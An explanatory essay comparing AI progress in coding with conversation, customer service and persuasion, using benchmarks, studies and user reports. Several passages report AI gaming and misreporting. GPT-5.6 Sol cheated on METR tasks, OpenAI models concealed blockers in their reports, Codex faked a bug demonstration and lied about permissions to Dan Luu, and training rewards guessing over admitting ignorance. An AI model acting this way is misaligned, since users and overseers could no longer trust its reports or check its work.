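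To prevent cheating, Epoch AI keeps about a third of the tests hidden, because a model could pass the visible ones by storing the right answers in a table. Epoch also scores the new version on a separate system without the original program, because a model could write a program that secretly called the original. The new version counts as a solution only if it passes every test, reproducing the original's output exactly.

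Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees that has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. The model took 14 hours and cost $251. Epoch believes an engineer without AI would have needed 2 to 17 weeks. On one of the largest tasks, a model worked for 19 days without human intervention and cost $2,600. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode task* reports that Opus 4.7 has the highest MirrorCode score, 56%, though every model failed the most complex programs. According to Import AI (2026), the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and could manage only simpler programs, such as a calendar.

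The original programs are public, so the models had probably seen their code in training. Epoch screened for memorisation and found that the models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed to rebuild some that they had. Memory may still have helped, but MirrorCode independently supports Greenblatt's view that AI can do weeks of programming when it has something to compare its work with.

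Greenblatt was less impressed by the AI's taste and judgment, by which he means the ability to make sensible decisions when the right one is not obvious. He thinks these are improving substantially more slowly than AI's general ability to act on its own. When he asked his system to improve some AI research software that experts had already optimised, it made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress. It was poor at finding ideas and deciding which to pursue, and spent most of its time on small adjustments. He thinks this is because judgment comes mainly from the initial training on text, which he guesses improves two or three times more slowly than AI overall, or from reinforcement learning in the same field. Good judgment learned in one field does not seem to carry over well to others.

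### When the same code gets two grades

People want more from code than that it passes the tests. Suppose the AI stops the billing program from charging customers twice by copying the table of electricity prices into five files. Every test passes, but the next time prices change, somebody will have to find and update all five copies, and if they miss one, some customers will get the wrong bill. A programmer reviewing the repair would probably send it back.

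The SWE-bench benchmark measures whether models can fix real problems in publicly available software, and it grades each fix by running the project's tests. When METR had maintainers of such projects review fixes that passed, they rejected half, either for poor code quality or for breaking the project's conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). A score based on tests can therefore be about twice as high as one based on whether maintainers would accept the fix. METR also says that agents' performance drops substantially when it judges their work as a whole instead of using an automatic score. The rejection rate does not by itself show how far AI is behind a competent programmer, because maintainers also reject work by people.

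Greenblatt had the same experience on a larger scale. His system did months of useful work, but the code was of low quality. He has since found methods that he thinks would have made most of it acceptable. Strict grading can also reject software that users would accept. The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only one that involved a rarely used command for editing dates. Few biologists would notice the failure, but under MirrorCode's rule these versions do not count as solutions.

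Measurements differ most over how to count cheating. In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which sometimes cheated on its tasks. Metavert reports that the horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as success. METR considered none of these measurements robust. A model that has learned to pass tests by any available means will score high on a weak test, and no one can tell from the score alone how the model passed.

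METR's November update included work that only people could grade. METR asked models to design new tests of AI that its researchers could use, and the researchers judged none of the designs good enough. Still, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", whereas every model had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six leading models on tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

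That same month, *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) gave figures on the tasks that OpenAI's staff actually hand to AI. OpenAI's models did worse on these than on METR's original tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, combined OpenAI's data with Google's and concluded that AI could complete real research tasks 80% of the time only if they were no longer than about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

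Greenblatt, who was considering 50% success, had put the gap between METR's tasks and typical tasks inside AI companies at a factor of only 2 or 3, which is hard to reconcile with Naam's estimate. Naam compares the companies' figures with an extrapolation from a general index of AI ability, not a direct measurement. A high success rate is also hard to reach if some of the tasks staff delegate are impossible, an objection Naam discusses. But even Greenblatt's smaller factor means that ordinary work at an AI company is harder for AI than benchmark tasks of the same length.

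Tests usually determine whether an AI's code is good, while people usually judge its replies to customers. If maintainers also graded the code, AI's lead in coding would shrink. The measured lag between the two skills therefore depends partly on who or what grades them, even when both seem to be at the same threshold.

### Why coding leads

Coding's lead may also have causes other than checkability. Models can learn from an enormous amount of public code and years of discussion about how to fix it, and AI companies have worked harder on coding than on any other skill. If the lead comes from companies' priorities, customer service should catch up soon after they turn their attention to it, but if it comes from checkability, someone will also have to find a way to grade the replies.

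Abundant data is surely necessary. Greenblatt attributes some of AI's skill at breaking into computer systems to how much it knows about the subject, and memorised code may have raised the MirrorCode scores. But written conversation is at least as plentiful as code, so the amount of data does not explain why AI should be better at coding than at conversation. Archives of conversation often don't record which replies worked, so they lack checks more than they lack text.

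Companies' priorities are harder to separate from checkability. Wiblin gives three reasons why companies have concentrated on coding: training works well there because feedback is plentiful, programmers are expensive so the market is large, and better coding helps the companies build better AI. The first reason is checkability again. Mathematics offers a partial test, since its results are often checkable but far fewer customers will pay for them. METR (2026) found time horizons in mathematics fairly similar to those in software, as one would expect if checkability matters more than the market. The test is only partial because AI companies have worked hard on mathematics too.

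Comparing software tasks with each other is more informative. METR's tasks and the projects in Greenblatt's trials involve the same programming languages and much the same public code, and companies want to automate both. A computer can also grade both, so developers can train models on similar work. Yet Greenblatt thinks that AI's horizon is about 20 times longer on projects where the model can easily check its own progress. Neither data nor commercial interest explains a gap that large. The factor of 20 is one researcher's estimate, and he mentions other differences, such as how well the projects suit gradual improvement and how unusual METR's remaining unsolved tasks are. Even so, checkability is the best supported of the three explanations, and commercial priority adds to its effect.

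This suggests that better records would close only part of the gap for customer service. If the electricity company tracked which explanations satisfied its customers, developers could train a model on the results. But when another customer asked why her bill had doubled, the model would have no test to run on its draft before sending it. It would have to judge whether it had interpreted her question correctly and had enough information to answer.

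## Admitting ignorance, asking what is missing and reporting failures

When the electricity company's records don't explain why a customer's bill has doubled, a good clerk says she doesn't know the reason yet and asks about anything that might explain it, such as whether the customer has bought an electric car. If she never finds the cause, she tells her manager instead of closing the case. Programmers need the same three skills with their colleagues every day, and none of them takes much charm. Several of the best coding models are unreliable at one or more of these skills, even though an AI that does months of programming ought to have learned them.

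### How often models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests and ranks AI models, uses a test called AA-Omniscience to measure how well models admit ignorance. Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it with 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, in fields such as business and the humanities. According to *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper on the test, a model must answer from memory, without a search engine or documents, and may decline to answer.

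Artificial Analysis calculates a model's "hallucination rate" by dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. At that rate, out of 400 questions the model did not answer correctly, it would have given wrong answers to 236 and admitted that it did not know the other 164. The other figures here come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published three weeks earlier.

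| Model | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, out of 400 | Declined, out of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 59% | 236 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 50% | 200 | 200 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 11% | 44 | 356 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 4% | 16 | 384 |

A model can have a low rate and still know little. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, on a September leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, and a program that declined every question would score zero. The rate also differs from the share of a model's answers that are wrong, which is what a user would notice. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) compared Argon with GPT-6 Astra on an earlier version of the test. Per 1,000 questions, GPT-6 Astra got 630 right and about 189 wrong and declined about 181. Argon got 500 right and 75 wrong and declined 425. So about 23% of GPT-6 Astra's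 answers were wrong, compared with 13% of Argon's, but Argon declined more than twice as often.

The two models scored almost equally, at 43 and 42, on the firm's overall index for the test, which subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do, and a customer deciding whether to switch off her heating might prefer Argon.

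The test measures a model's memory, but an electricity company would give its system the customer's records, so these rates don't predict how many customers would get a wrong answer. They do indicate what a model tends to do when it has no good answer, and customers will still ask some questions that the records don't settle.

Skill at coding also does not seem to require a habit of guessing. When Gemini 4 Carbon came out, it scored 59 on the same firm's index of coding agents, second only to Claude Opus 5.5 at 62, and its hallucination rate was less than a quarter of Opus's.

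### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) gave the best-known explanation of why models guess. It has two parts, the first of which concerns the initial training on text. A model can learn spelling or grammar from endless examples, but it can learn a fact such as a stranger's birthday only from the texts that mention it. They argue that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model will get at least about a fifth of birthday questions wrong at the end of this stage. They asked one leading model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

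Later training could teach the model to decline such questions. The second part of their argument explains why it often does not, and it takes only a line of arithmetic. Say that a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs c points. If the model has a probability p of being right, a guess is worth on average:

p − (1 − p) × c

Most tests of AI set c, the penalty for a wrong answer, at zero. A guess with a 20% chance of being right is then worth +0.2 points and declining is worth nothing, so the model should always guess. If a wrong answer loses three points, the same guess is worth 0.2 − 0.8 × 3, or −2.2. Guessing raises the expected score only when p, the chance of being right, is greater than c/(1 + c), which is 75% when the penalty is three points. Kalai and colleagues found that almost all of the popular tests they examined, including the software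 test SWE-bench, gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. A developer who picks the version of a model that scores best will therefore tend to pick one that guesses. The researchers proposed that tests state the penalty in the question, so that a model can decide whether it is sure enough to answer.

AA-Omniscience's index already penalizes wrong answers. It sets c at one, so guessing raises a model's expected score only if the guess is more likely to be right than wrong. When Artificial Analysis introduced the test, all but three of the models it had tried gave more wrong answers than right ones.

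The same arithmetic applies to training on checkable tasks. In the faulty billing program example, an attempt that ended with "I could not find the fault" would score 0, the same as a wrong repair. This training never favours admitting failure over a wrong repair, and it favours a lucky repair over both. This may do little harm in programming, because the tests catch bad guesses. Artificial Analysis itself points out that attempts that might fail are useful when coding a new feature, but that nobody should make up a fact.

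If this is right, the training that put coding ahead may also have taught models a habit that is bad for conversation. But the incentive cannot be the whole explanation. Google's models have had to compete on the same public tests as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and Google also trains its models to code, yet their hallucination rates are a small fraction of the other two companies'. A developer can evidently overcome the incentive if it wants to, and developers have more reason to do so now that AA-Omniscience is one of the nine tests in Artificial Analysis's main ranking.

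### Requests that leave something out

A model can also lack information that the user could supply in a sentence. When a request is vague, asking is often the quickest way to settle what the program should do.

In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether coding agents ask for missing information. They took real reports of software faults from SWE-bench and had a language model rewrite each one as a vaguer summary that left out important details. Agents then received the full report, the vague one alone, or the vague one plus a simulated user who had read the full report and would answer questions. Agents that asked questions did much better than agents working from the vague report alone, by up to 74%. But the models seldom asked without encouragement. They also had trouble telling vague reports from complete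 ones, so when encouraged to ask, they could ask about reports that already contained everything they needed.

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tests how models perform when missing details arrive later without the model having to ask. A simulated user revealed a complete instruction in pieces, at most one per message. A request might begin with "write a function that works out a customer's bill", continue with "electricity is half price at night", and end with "round down to the nearest penny". The tasks included programs, database queries, arithmetic problems and summaries. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance was on average 39% lower than when models received the whole instruction at once.

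When the researchers put all the pieces into one message as a list, the models did about 95% as well as with the original instruction, so cutting up the wording did not cause the problem. When the pieces came in separate messages, the models' good attempts got only moderately worse, but the difference between their good and bad attempts more than doubled. Models usually failed because they offered a complete solution after the first message or two, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then built on those assumptions even when later messages contradicted them. Repeating all the earlier details at the end of the conversation recovered only part of the loss.

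Both experiments used models that are now far behind the best, so the percentages are out of date. The simulated users were also unusually easy to work with, because each had a complete description of the task and told the truth about it. Galois's clients would have been harder to work with, because they had never considered the situations its engineers asked about.

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had made progress on this. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model infers minor missing details from context and asks the user only when the answer might affect the result. In Codex, the company's coding agent, it can ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If the user doesn't reply, it makes sensible assumptions where it can, but waits before making a consequential decision. OpenAI also said that earlier models sometimes treated a new message as a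 new goal and lost track of the original request, a fault much like the one Laban and colleagues had studied. These are OpenAI's descriptions of its own product, and it gave no score for how well the model chose its questions.

Two months later, users complained that its successor had gone backwards. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reported that despite the models' impressive benchmark results, early testers had met unproductive loops, confusing responses and tasks declared finished too soon. OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements, but accepted that the models could be better to use. Ten days after the launch, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, wrote that the model solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted, a kind of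 problem he had thought was over. Most of the feedback he had seen was negative, though some people liked the model and he considered it highly useful to anyone who knew how to set up its work.

Users' complaints are weaker evidence than an experiment, because annoyed users write more than satisfied ones. But the complaints match what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said when announcing the models. He said they were very smart and that the company had more work to do on making them "nice to work with".

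Deciding whether to ask takes the same kind of arithmetic as deciding whether to guess. Suppose an agent is 80% sure which of two electricity tariffs its user means, and choosing the wrong one would waste an hour of her time. Going ahead without asking would waste 12 minutes on average, so the agent should ask if the question takes her two minutes to answer. If it is 99% sure, going ahead would waste only 36 seconds on average, so it should not ask. But on a coding benchmark there is usually nobody to ask, and an agent that stops to wait for an answer fails the task. Training on thousands of similar tasks therefore does little to teach a model when asking is worthwhile.

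Users may not want many questions either. In *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer*, ezyang imagines an experienced engineer who has just joined a large company to lead a project lasting several years. Before writing code for the project, she would read documents, talk to people, take on small starter tasks and watch how colleagues deal with emergencies, until she understood what the project needed. People expect an AI assistant, in contrast, to put following instructions first. A user may accept a few questions about the task, but would be surprised if a coding agent asked about other teams and the organisation's priorities for the next six months.

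ezyang concludes that even a model capable of working like the engineer may never receive a request to do so. The argument puts some of the shortfall down to the people giving the instructions, and it is a reason not to judge what a model could ask from what it does ask. It does not excuse the agents in the experiment by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, who had a user waiting with exactly the details they lacked.

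### Obstacles missing from the report

When an agent has worked alone for hours, its user depends on its report to know what it did. For example, if the agent couldn't open the file of last year's electricity prices and used this year's instead, the program may still run and pass its tests. The agent needs to tell the user about the substitution, because otherwise she has no reason to check for it.

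OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests the company's newest models failed more often than their predecessors to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI then added instructions to Codex that substantially reduced these omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the models, has a page on the problem titled "Blocker Deception". Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's other alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend.

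Another kind of honesty had just improved. OpenAI reported in September that, in one evaluation, GPT-6 Astra was a third as likely as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to misstate its own capabilities and the tools available to it. People who are truthful about what they can do are often also forthcoming about what went wrong, but here the second trait declined in November after the first had improved in September.

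Artificial Analysis found a similar decline in an outside test. GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper of the two new models, scored 14 points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol on a benchmark of questions about existing code, because it was more likely to leave key facts out of its answers. Explaining code is one of the conversational tasks closest to programming, yet Sol got worse at it while gaining two points on the firm's general ranking.

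Agents sometimes do more than leave things out. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the programmer Dan Luu describes asking Codex, then running an earlier GPT-5 model, to find which change to a program had introduced a bug. He gave it two dates between which the change must have happened. Codex first named a change made after the later date, then one or two others that were also obviously wrong. Its next candidate looked plausible. When Luu asked for proof, Codex told him that it had written a test and confirmed the result.

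Luu asked for a video of the bug in the real program. Codex falsely said it lacked permission to record one and offered a video from a simpler setup, which showed the feature working before the change and failing after it. Something about the video bothered Luu, so he tried both versions by hand. He found that the candidate was wrong and that Codex had faked the evidence by building an environment designed to make the bug appear.

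The next change that Codex named was the right one. Luu thinks the agent still saved him a great deal of time, and he began using agents more heavily because of it. That makes sense for programming, where he could run both versions and check the result himself, but it would be harder to defend in an office that sends electricity bills to customers, who can't check them that way. One man's story about a model that is now out of date can't show how common such fabrication was. It does rule out the explanation that the agent was too clumsy with words or pictures to report what it had found, because faking a convincing demonstration of a bug takes a good idea of what would convince the person watching.

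Training may encourage this, since a grader who sees only the final report can reward a confident false account of success as readily as a true one. Mowshowitz similarly suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it. If training is the cause, the remedy is a grader that is told about the missing file and checks whether the report mentions it. Developers can set this up easily by removing the file themselves.

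### Missing abilities or untrained habits

Whether these failings matter for the order in which skills arrive depends on how hard they are to fix. A model might lack an ability, like a person who can't tell which of her memories are reliable. Or it might have the ability but seldom use it because training didn't reward using it. A developer could correct the second problem with a few lines of instructions or a change to the scoring, perhaps within weeks, but a missing ability could take much longer to add.

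The simplest way to tell the difference is to change the instructions, because an instruction cannot give a model new knowledge. The instructions that OpenAI added to Codex substantially reduced the omissions, so in at least some of those cases the models could identify the obstacle and say what it was. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports similar evidence from a small experiment on older models. Researchers gave the models 50 questions and told them to abstain from any that the supplied evidence could not answer. GPT-4o abstained from all of those, but it also declined 10% of the questions that it could have answered.

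Some models explain a made-up concept because the question assumes it exists, even when they could have said that it does not. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested six openly available models on made-up concepts. The models invented a meaning 33.4% of the time when asked what a concept meant, but wrongly said that it existed only 16.2% of the time when asked whether it did.

Models that know about the same amount can differ in how often they admit ignorance, which also suggests that admitting it is a matter of habit. *KGHaluBench* (2026) found that two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each gave sound descriptions for 38.8% of the subjects in the benchmark's questions. Llama gave false descriptions for 30% and declined the rest, while Gemma gave false ones for 58.67% and hardly ever declined. Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the share of false answers among all responses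 that were not correct, which gives about 49% for Llama and 96% for Gemma.

The same thing can happen between successive versions of one company's models. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's rate fell from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. The rate rose again with GPT-6.2 Astra. A more intelligent successor would be unlikely to lose an ability that came from greater intelligence, but it could easily lose a habit if the developer was adjusting the training for another purpose, such as shorter answers or lower cost.

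But part of the skill is a real ability, because a model has to decline the right questions, which is harder to train than declining more often. *KGHaluBench* found that Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5-Mini each declined about half of all its questions, and it suggested that this could severely limit the models' usefulness. In *PhantomBench*, the models that were best at refusing to explain made-up concepts also tended to refuse more often when the concept was real.

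Google's models are the best evidence on whether a developer can avoid this exchange. Argon's 4% might reflect extreme caution, since it answers fewer questions correctly than its strongest rivals. Caution is a weaker explanation for Carbon, which got 58% of the questions right, ten points more than Argon, and only about 5% wrong. Claude Opus 5.5's published scores imply that it got about 65% right and 17% wrong. Opus therefore answered about 20 more questions in every hundred than Carbon did, but got only about seven more right. The comparison is rough because the two models don't know exactly the same things. Still, it looks as though Opus would have done better to decline most of the questions that it answered and Carbon didn't, since a mistake cancels a correct answer under the index's rule.

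Carbon can therefore judge fairly well what it knows, and it is also one of the best coding models. The gap between coding and admitting ignorance, at least on questions of fact, has nearly closed in one company's models but remains wide in others'. Different training priorities would explain this much better than a barrier that no developer has overcome.

Reporting failures looks similar, though the evidence is thinner. OpenAI's instructions reduced the omissions without eliminating them, and a user cannot tell which reports are still incomplete. Asking what is missing is the least settled of the three. The agents in the 2025 experiments used answers well when they got them, so part of the problem was that they did not ask. They were also poor at noticing that a request was incomplete, and an instruction to ask more questions does not fix that. Noticing requires some idea of what the user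 might have meant and which differences between those possibilities would matter to her.

That judgment is also harder to train. A developer can reward a model for declining to answer a factual question using only a list of questions and their answers. But to reward it for asking the electricity customer whether she has bought a car, the developer has to find out whether the car was the reason for the bill and whether she would have mentioned it anyway.

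## Customer service and persuasion

Companies already let AI talk to the public, although it still needs to get better at asking questions. It handles shoppers' payment problems in writing and answers phone calls from people who want satellite internet. A computer cannot grade most of these conversations, but it can check the outcome of some requests, such as whether a refund was for the right amount. Researchers have built the best-known tests of customer service around such requests.

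### Tests with a simulated customer

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) became the standard test of AI in customer service. The researchers developed it at Sierra, which sells AI for this work. The AI plays a service agent for a shop or an airline. It receives a written policy and tools for reading and changing the company's database. Another language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent cannot see.

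One of these customers, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop will do only one of these, she wants whichever saves her more, and to know both amounts. Her instructions add that she is in debt, sad and very brief. To pass, the agent must return the bottle, change nothing else in the database, and include the figures 54.04 and 41.64 in its messages. A computer checks this when the conversation ends. The researchers rewrote each customer's instructions until only one final state of the database could be correct.

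This makes customer service checkable, but the check is incomplete. An agent could break the shop's policy by returning the bottle before Davis confirms, and still pass. The agent also gets no credit for being clear or kind. The doubled electricity bill would be hard to include as a task, because explaining it well doesn't change the database.

Yao and colleagues also wanted to know whether an agent would get the same request right every time. They defined pass^k as the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. If each attempt succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, then eight in a row succeed with probability 0.9^8, or about 43%. To estimate pass^k for a task with c successes in n attempts, they calculate:

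C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, so the formula gives the share of k-attempt groups that contain no failure. With three successes in four attempts, three of the six possible pairs contain no failure, so pass^2 is one half.

Programmers more often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt has a 90% chance of success, at least one of eight will almost always succeed, and programmers can find it by running the program's tests. A customer-service agent can't rely on repeated attempts because it has only one chance with each customer.

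The 43% figure holds only if every task is equally hard. An agent that always succeeded on nine tasks in ten and always failed on the tenth would have both an average and a pass^8 of 90%. Real agents fall between these two cases. In 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of attempts at the shop's tasks, which would give a pass^8 of about 2% if all the tasks were equally hard. The measured figure was nearly 25%, so GPT-4o's failures were partly concentrated on particular requests. A company can learn to send those requests to its staff.

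Yao and colleagues examined 36 of GPT-4o's failures. In more than half, the agent had given the customer wrong or incomplete information or entered the wrong details in the database. In another quarter it had misunderstood the shop's rules, and in most of the rest it had dealt with only part of a request that had several parts. Few of the failures had much to do with manners or fluency.

### Customers who have to act, and policies nobody has summarised

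In technical support, the customer often has to carry out the repair. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) therefore gave the simulated customer a simulated phone with settings that only the customer could change. If the agent suspected that the phone was in airplane mode, it had to get the customer to check. Some of the customers were easy to work with. Others played a 64-year-old retired librarian who gets flustered, finds step-by-step instructions confusing and shares information only when asked.

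Barres and colleagues then tested the models without a customer, giving them a written summary of the problem and letting them operate the phone themselves. The faults and repairs were the same, so the difference in success rate roughly measures how much harder the task is when a model has to work through another person. The success rate was 18 percentage points lower with a customer than without one for GPT-4.1, and 25 points lower for o4-mini, another OpenAI model. In mid-2025, then, these models' ability to communicate lagged behind their ability to solve the same problem alone.

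The next test made the company's rules harder to find. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* describes a simulated bank with 698 internal documents. A typical request requires information from about 19 of them and nine or ten database actions. A customer might dispute a payment and ask for a higher credit limit. The policies for these two requests interact, so the agent has to handle the requests in the right order.

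The table compares early scores from the tests' creators with the best recent ones. The recent scores come from LLM Stats' *Tau2 Retail* and *Tau2 Telecom*, from Shopot for the airline, and from Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* for the bank. All are for single attempts.

| Test | Early score | Best recent score |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | 61% (GPT-4o, June 2024) | 92% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Airline | 35% (GPT-4o, June 2024) | 80% (Claude Fable 5) |
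| Phone support | 49% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, June 2025) | 99% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Bank | 25.5% (GPT-5.2, March 2026) | 51% (Qwen3.8 Max) |

The difficulty of working through a customer had almost disappeared from the phone test by early 2026, less than a year after Barres and colleagues measured it. Mistakes by the simulated customer may explain some of the remaining failures on the older tests. Barres and colleagues read through conversations and found that such mistakes prevented success in 12% of those with the shop and 13% of those with the airline. Sierra has since corrected errors in the older tasks.

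The banking test is still hard, even though its best score has doubled since March. Part of that rise may come from a version that fixed grading errors, which Artificial Analysis (2026) adopted in August. The firm dropped the test from its main index in September, according to the newsletter The Code, so the ranking may lack some of the strongest recent models. When GPT-5.5 led Sierra's own ranking with 37.4%, its pass^4, which measures how often a model completes the same task in all four attempts, was 20.6%.

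Most of the difficulty in Sierra's banking test does not seem to come from talking to the customer. Even when Sierra gave the models the relevant documents, so they didn't have to search, the best score was only about 40%. Some models did everything the customer asked and then added something she hadn't asked for, such as filing a fraud dispute when she only wanted a new card. The stronger models searched the documents again whenever she mentioned something new, and stopped when they had done what she wanted.

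These scores are hard to compare with the same models' coding scores, because the coding tasks would occupy a skilled programmer, while a trained clerk handles requests like the airline's all day. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 62 on Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents in September and gets 79% on the airline test, but this doesn't show that it serves airline passengers better than it programs. The models' rankings on coding and customer service also don't match closely. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was eight points behind Fable 5.1 on coding, but its 50.5% on the banking test is within a point of the best score.

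Comparing models with people is more useful. Leading models can finish programming tasks that would take a person a week, but they get half of these bank requests wrong, and a bank would not keep a clerk who did that. By that standard, service lags behind coding on the bank test, but there is hardly any gap on the phone test.

### Speaking instead of writing

Many customers prefer to call. In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) had the simulated customer speak in 278 of the shop, airline and phone-support tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 completed 85% of these tasks in writing. Voice agents completed 31% to 51% with clear audio, and 26% to 38% when the researchers added background noise and a variety of accents. A misheard name could make a call fail, because the agent then could not find the customer's account.

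In Sierra's *τ-voice*, the best voice score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, mostly because of a model from Elon Musk's company xAI that reasons before it answers. The written and spoken tasks are identical, so they allow a rare direct measurement of how far voice lags behind text. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, scores 54% in writing, and voice agents passed that score about a year later. Basenor's *Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0* (2026) puts the same xAI model at only 52.1% and its July successor at 56.5%, which would make the lag about 15 months.

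Voice agents have almost mastered conversational timing. In Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*, the best agent scores 98.9% on a test of when to speak, when to wait and how to handle interruptions. But an agent can be pleasant to talk to without being the best at solving the user's problem. In a comparison by Artificial Analysis (2026), the agent that people most liked talking to completed 74.6% of its tasks, while the most successful agent completed 94.7%.

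OpenAI's voice models now manage the conversation and pass queries to its latest text models, Axios reported in July (*OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models*, 2026). If this works well, improvements in text models should reach phone conversations much sooner than they used to.

### Changing people's minds

Persuasion depends almost entirely on communication, so AI should be bad at it if its communication in general lagged behind its programming. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group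 chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

The human persuaders included winners of an online persuasion tournament and debaters who had competed at world championships. The debaters chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could win bonuses of £1,000. AI moved opinions by about 14 points more than the neutral chat did and 6 points more than the debaters did. The researchers then gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at key moments. This narrowed AI's lead to about 4 points.

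Speed seems to explain most of AI's advantage. The AI wrote 294 words per message and replied within a second, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, it did no better than the coached debaters. At that pace and length, the AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and the number of claims predicted persuasion well across people and AI. People who relied on stories, shared values or careful listening were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts.

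In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 competed against 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers increased donations by an average of 6.6 pence per person and Claude by 21.3 pence. Participants also rated Claude more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to.

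After five to ten months, AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people the researchers could survey again, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later. The participants were paid strangers typing into a chat window, so a canvasser on the doorstep or a friend might do better.

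Even with those limits, the results are hard to reconcile with a general lag in communication. The researchers used ordinary models and gave them only instructions, and no model could test its argument before sending it. Models can evidently reach expert level in a skill without that kind of check.

But persuasion is scored on average, so an AI that fails with many people can still beat a debater. Customer service has to work for each customer, and it involves records, rules and permission to act, none of which the persuaders needed. AI's skill at persuasion could even do harm in customer service, because customers will probably believe a model that guesses why their electricity bill has doubled. Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and that participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

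### Companies that use AI for service

AI helped support staff well before it could replace any of them. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 support agents as their company introduced an assistant that suggested replies during written chats. Agents could use, edit or ignore the suggestions. The company gave agents access at different times, so the study could compare those who had the assistant with those who did not yet have it. The assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced agents gained the most, while the best agents worked slightly faster but slightly less well.

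The assistant used a model from the GPT-3 generation, which could write only short pieces of code. So AI did not become useful to customer service workers noticeably later than it did to programmers.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, let AI answer customers directly. According to Perspective AI's *Klarna AI Customer Service*, the company claimed in 2024 that its assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in the first month, done the work of about 700 full-time agents, and solved problems in under two minutes instead of 11. Klarna expected it to add $40 million to that year's profit. If the assistant got the easier questions, though, it would have been faster even if it was no more skilled than the agents.

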